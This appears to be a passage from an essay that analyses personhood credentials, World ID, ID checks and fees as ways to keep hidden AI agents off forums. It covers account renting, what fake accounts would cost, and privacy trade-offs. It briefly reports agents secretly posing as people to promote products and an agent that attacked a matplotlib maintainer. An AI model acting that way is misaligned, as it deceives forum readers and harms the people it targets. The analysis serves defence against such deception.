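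A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real and distinct person without revealing their identity. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues base the idea on two things they think AI can't do: pass as a person offline and forge strong cryptography.

1. A person enrols with an issuer, such as a government or a company. The issuer checks that they are real and haven't enrolled before, using an identity document, a body measurement or the word of people it already trusts.
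2. The person's phone creates a private key, which it keeps, and a public key, which goes on the issuer's list of valid credentials.
3. When a forum asks for proof, the phone shows that it holds a private key matching some public key on the list, without showing which one. This is a zero-knowledge proof, a procedure that convinces the checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.
4. The phone also calculates a number called a nullifier from the private key and the forum's name. The forum stores it.
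5. If the same number turns up with a second account, the forum knows that this person already has one and can refuse.
6. The credential expires after a while, or the issuer checks the holder again, which limits the use of stolen credentials.

The nullifier is *n* = *H*(*k*, *s*), where *k* is the private key, *s* is the site's name and *H* is a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. A person always gets the same *n* at one forum but a different *n* at every other, so two forums can't match people by comparing their lists of nullifiers. The issuer also can't tell where anyone has used a credential.

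A forum could allow each person three accounts instead of one, so that a member can, for example, ask about a divorce under a separate name. It can also make a ban last by refusing new accounts with the banned person's number.

The credential partly solves the problem of false accusations that Lamo and Calo raised. The eccentric critic of a local politician in their example could show, without giving a name, that a real person holds the account, but still couldn't prove that a person wrote the posts.

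Operators could also use credentials openly. Adler and colleagues suggest linking several agents to one unnamed person, which would let readers see that fifty labelled agents praising a kettle share an operator. Crowdfund Insider reports that World, the project behind the best-known personhood system, already offers a tool for attaching proof of a human backer to an agent.

### World ID in 2026

World ID is a system from World, a company that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded. People enrol at an Orb, a device about the size of a football that photographs their irises. According to *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026), World keeps no central database of individuals and encrypts each record so that the company can't read it. When a service such as Zoom asks for proof, the user's phone camera and an app check them against that record.

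Only one of the three kinds of World ID proof requires an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). "Proof of Human" uses the Orb to show that someone is a unique person. "Proof of Presence" relies on a quick phone check, and "Proof of Attributes" confirms details such as age from government documents. Each company that uses World ID chooses the level it wants, so a forum that accepted Proof of Presence might learn little more than it would from a passkey.

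About 17.9 million people had verified themselves by April 2026, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). Even if all of them used Reddit every day, they would make up less than 15% of its daily users.

A missing credential is weak evidence that an account is an agent until most honest members have one. Suppose a forum has 9,500 people and 500 hidden agents, and no agent has a credential. If 15% of the people verify themselves, 8,575 accounts remain unverified, and only about 6% of those are agents. If 90% of the people verify themselves, 1,450 accounts remain unverified, and 34% of those are agents.

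### Government ID

Identity documents are the most precise way to identify a person, but they also pose the greatest risk to privacy. PPC Land reports that Reddit considers ID checks the "least secure, least private, and least preferred" option. Reddit plans to use them only where the law requires it, as age-verification rules do in the UK and Australia. A third party would check the documents, so Reddit would never receive them.

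ID checks can also be weaker than they look. Adler and colleagues warn that AI can produce a realistic selfie of someone holding a driving licence, and that criminals sell photos of real people holding their passports. Some passports and national ID cards contain a chip with signed data, which is much harder to fake than a photo. But even a perfect ID check shows only who opened the account, and that person can immediately hand it to an agent.

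### Renting a person

Personhood credentials have the same weakness. Adler and colleagues expect that if one credential can verify many accounts, "authentication farms" will appear, where people pass the checks and hand the accounts to AI. They concede that a platform may struggle to tell when a member has done this. It would have to look for signs such as activity at all hours, and would face the same difficulties of detection as before.

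The best evidence on renting comes from Idena, a cryptocurrency network that tried to give each person one account, one vote and an equal reward. Every one to three weeks, all members had to solve six picture puzzles in the same two minutes, which made it hard for one person to maintain several accounts. Idena also locked a fifth of each account's earnings. Anyone who sold an account could still cancel it by withdrawing that money, so buyers had little reason to trust sellers.

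Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman found in *Compressed to 0* (2024) that these defences kept out bots and discouraged people from selling their accounts, but not from renting them out. "Puppeteers" paid people to solve the puzzles and kept control of their keys. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of the accounts, and three of them controlled about 19%. Each account earned between $2 and $14 per round, enough to pay someone in Russia or Indonesia for half an hour's work.

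Ohlhaver and colleagues partly inferred the 40% figure, using transactions to work out who had access to the keys. But operators with about 14% of all accounts admitted paying people. One co-author founded Idena, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate its failure.

Idena pays every account, which gave puppeteers an income. Forums don't, but a company that sells hormone treatments could use its sales revenue to rent forum accounts. Iris scans don't rule out renting either. Ohlhaver and colleagues mention allegations that people have sold World ID accounts. A face check at every login would make this harder, but the person could still log in and then let an agent post.

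### What 1,000 accounts would cost

*The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* suggests judging these services by how much a person must pay for each additional credential. Ideally, the first would be free and any more would be impossible to get. Email addresses fail badly on this measure because the thousandth costs about as little as the first.

If a forum strictly limits each person to one account, an operator who wants 1,000 accounts needs 1,000 people. At Idena's rates, renting them would cost at most about $2,000 to $14,000 for each round of verification, since the puppeteers presumably paid people less than the accounts earned. That could reach $168,000 a year if the forum required new proof every month, but the operator might pay only once if it required proof yearly. These prices come from a small network in 2022, so they are a rough guide at best.

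The number of people an operator needs also depends on the forum's rules. If the forum accepts credentials from *I* issuers and allows *A* accounts per credential, the operator needs *N* / (*I* × *A*) people to run *N* accounts, assuming each person can enrol with every issuer.

| Issuers accepted | Accounts allowed per credential | People needed for 1,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
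| 4 | 1 | 250 |
| 4 | 3 | 84 |

An operator can also reuse the same rented people at other forums. Each forum receives a different nullifier for each person, so 1,000 people could supply 1,000 accounts at every forum that accepts their credentials, and a ban at one would not affect the others.

Even so, the limit makes hiding agents riskier, because after each ban the operator needs another person to get back into that forum. Recruits can also cause trouble. Some of Idena's puppeteers complained that participants had taken back "their" funds, and any one of 1,000 paid strangers could tell a journalist about the scheme. The Zurich researchers would have needed 34 people for their accounts, which is possible but would have been much harder to keep secret.

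*Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) argues that an attacker who has to hire one person for every identity hasn't defeated the system, since the number of people still equals the number of identities. This is a reasonable standard for stopping one person from posing as many, but it isn't enough for product recommendations. If 1,000 people rent out their accounts to praise a kettle they have never used, readers will see 1,000 real people recommending it.

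The limit doesn't stop a single agent. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer, could have verified the agent's account in person and then left it running. A "human" badge would have made matters worse, because the maintainer was relieved to know that no obsessive person had written the attack. "A verified person holds this account" would be a more accurate label. Verification would still have let the project ban the operator as well as the agent, since a new account would have needed someone else's credential.

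### Privacy, exclusion and power

Several Reddit users said they would leave if the site made ID checks compulsory. Huffman's answer is to have an outside company do the checks. In Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026), he promises that Reddit won't learn anyone's real identity and that the company won't learn their username.

That arrangement doesn't help people who distrust the checking company. Open Rights Group's *Roblox, Reddit and Discord users compelled to use biometric ID system* (2026) objects to Persona's face scans for online age checks. Peter Thiel, a major investor in Persona, co-founded Palantir, which supplies data tools to US immigration enforcement. A personhood credential requires less trust because the issuer checks each person once and never learns which sites they visit. An issuer that relies on identity documents can record that someone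 has used a passport number without recording which credential they received.

Biometric systems carry an extra risk, because nobody can replace an iris after a leak. Outsiders also find it hard to confirm that a scanner can't secretly copy data. World's product chief told Fortune that everything is open source and open to audit, but Adler and colleagues point out that publishing a device's design doesn't prove every unit follows it.

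Other people can't enrol at all. Around 850 million people have no official identity document, according to Adler and colleagues, and refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential. An Orb requires no document, but people have to travel to one. Accepting credentials from several kinds of issuer would help. So would letting unverified members post at a limited rate, which would restrict agents much more than people. Still, an optional badge can become compulsory in practice if readers ignore everyone without one.

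Issuers would also gain a lot of power. A dishonest issuer could create credentials for people who don't exist, and a hostile government could refuse them to dissidents. Adler and colleagues warn that an issuer with its own cryptocurrency may have financial interests that conflict with its users'. World has such a token, and its foundation raised $52 million by selling some in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*). InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома* (2026) reported that the company behind World had begun laying off staff a month earlier. If a forum's only issuer failed, new members would have no way to verify themselves.

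The usual remedy for this is to have several competing issuers. It is a good one, but it lets each person hold more credentials. With four issuers instead of one, the operator in the earlier example needs 250 people instead of 1,000. Adler and colleagues accept this trade-off because a small fixed number of credentials per person still prevents large-scale deception.

The danger is greatest for members who would be arrested if anyone identified them. A nullifier hides them from the forum and the issuer, but not from someone who takes their phone. Anyone with the private key can calculate the number for a particular forum and, if they also have the forum's records, look up the account. People may also stay silent because they don't trust the mathematics. A forum with such members should probably keep a way to take part without a credential, even though agents will use it too.

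A lasting ban is also harder on members whom moderators ban by mistake. Today they can open another account, but if each person had only one credential, they would be locked out until someone heard their appeal. Forums that adopt credentials therefore need a better appeals process than most have now.

### Cheaper barriers

Most forums can't place Orbs or negotiate with governments, but they can make accounts harder to get in simpler ways.

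| Barrier | What an operator needs for 1,000 accounts | Honest people it may keep out |
|---|---|---|
| Unique phone number | 1,000 virtual numbers | People who won't share a number |
| Minimum account age | Patience, or old accounts bought from others | Newcomers |
| Joining fee of $5 | $5,000 | People with little money |
| Invitation or vouching | Members willing to let the accounts in | People who know nobody there |

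No published trial seems to have compared these barriers on a working forum, so most of the evidence is indirect. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that the underground trade in registering accounts was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year in 2022. Though the range is very wide, it suggests that businesses were paying to get past phone checks and similar hurdles as a routine expense.

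One advantage of a fee is that the operator must pay it again after every ban. It works best against agents that bring in little money, such as a hobbyist's experiment, and worst against profitable ones. A company that earns $300 from each customer needs only 17 sales to recover the $5,000. A minimum account age has a similar purpose. One Reddit moderator wanted accounts to be at least a year old before they could hide their posting history, to make bot farming harder. But waiting is easy to automate, and operators can use old accounts, as the fox8 botnet's operators did.

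Invitations don't stop a determined operator either. Idena required them, and the puppeteers still brought in their recruits. Idena made this worse by rewarding members whose invitations led to new accounts, which a forum doesn't need to do.

Vouching can show that a person exists, but it is worse at showing that they have only one account. Adler and colleagues note that someone with several separate groups of friends could get a credential through each. Fake members can also vouch for one another. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* describes systems that sort members into small groups at random to check each other. Some groups will by chance contain only an attacker's fake identities, which can then confirm one another without anyone turning up. In the paper's example, each fake identity has roughly a 10% chance of landing in such a group in every round, and the chance grows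 as the attacker adds more.

Invitations probably work best in small forums where members know one another, because moderators can see who let an agent in and stop that member from inviting others. They would suit a software project with thirty regular contributors, but not the thyroid forum, where someone with tingling lips at two in the morning may not know any member who could invite them.
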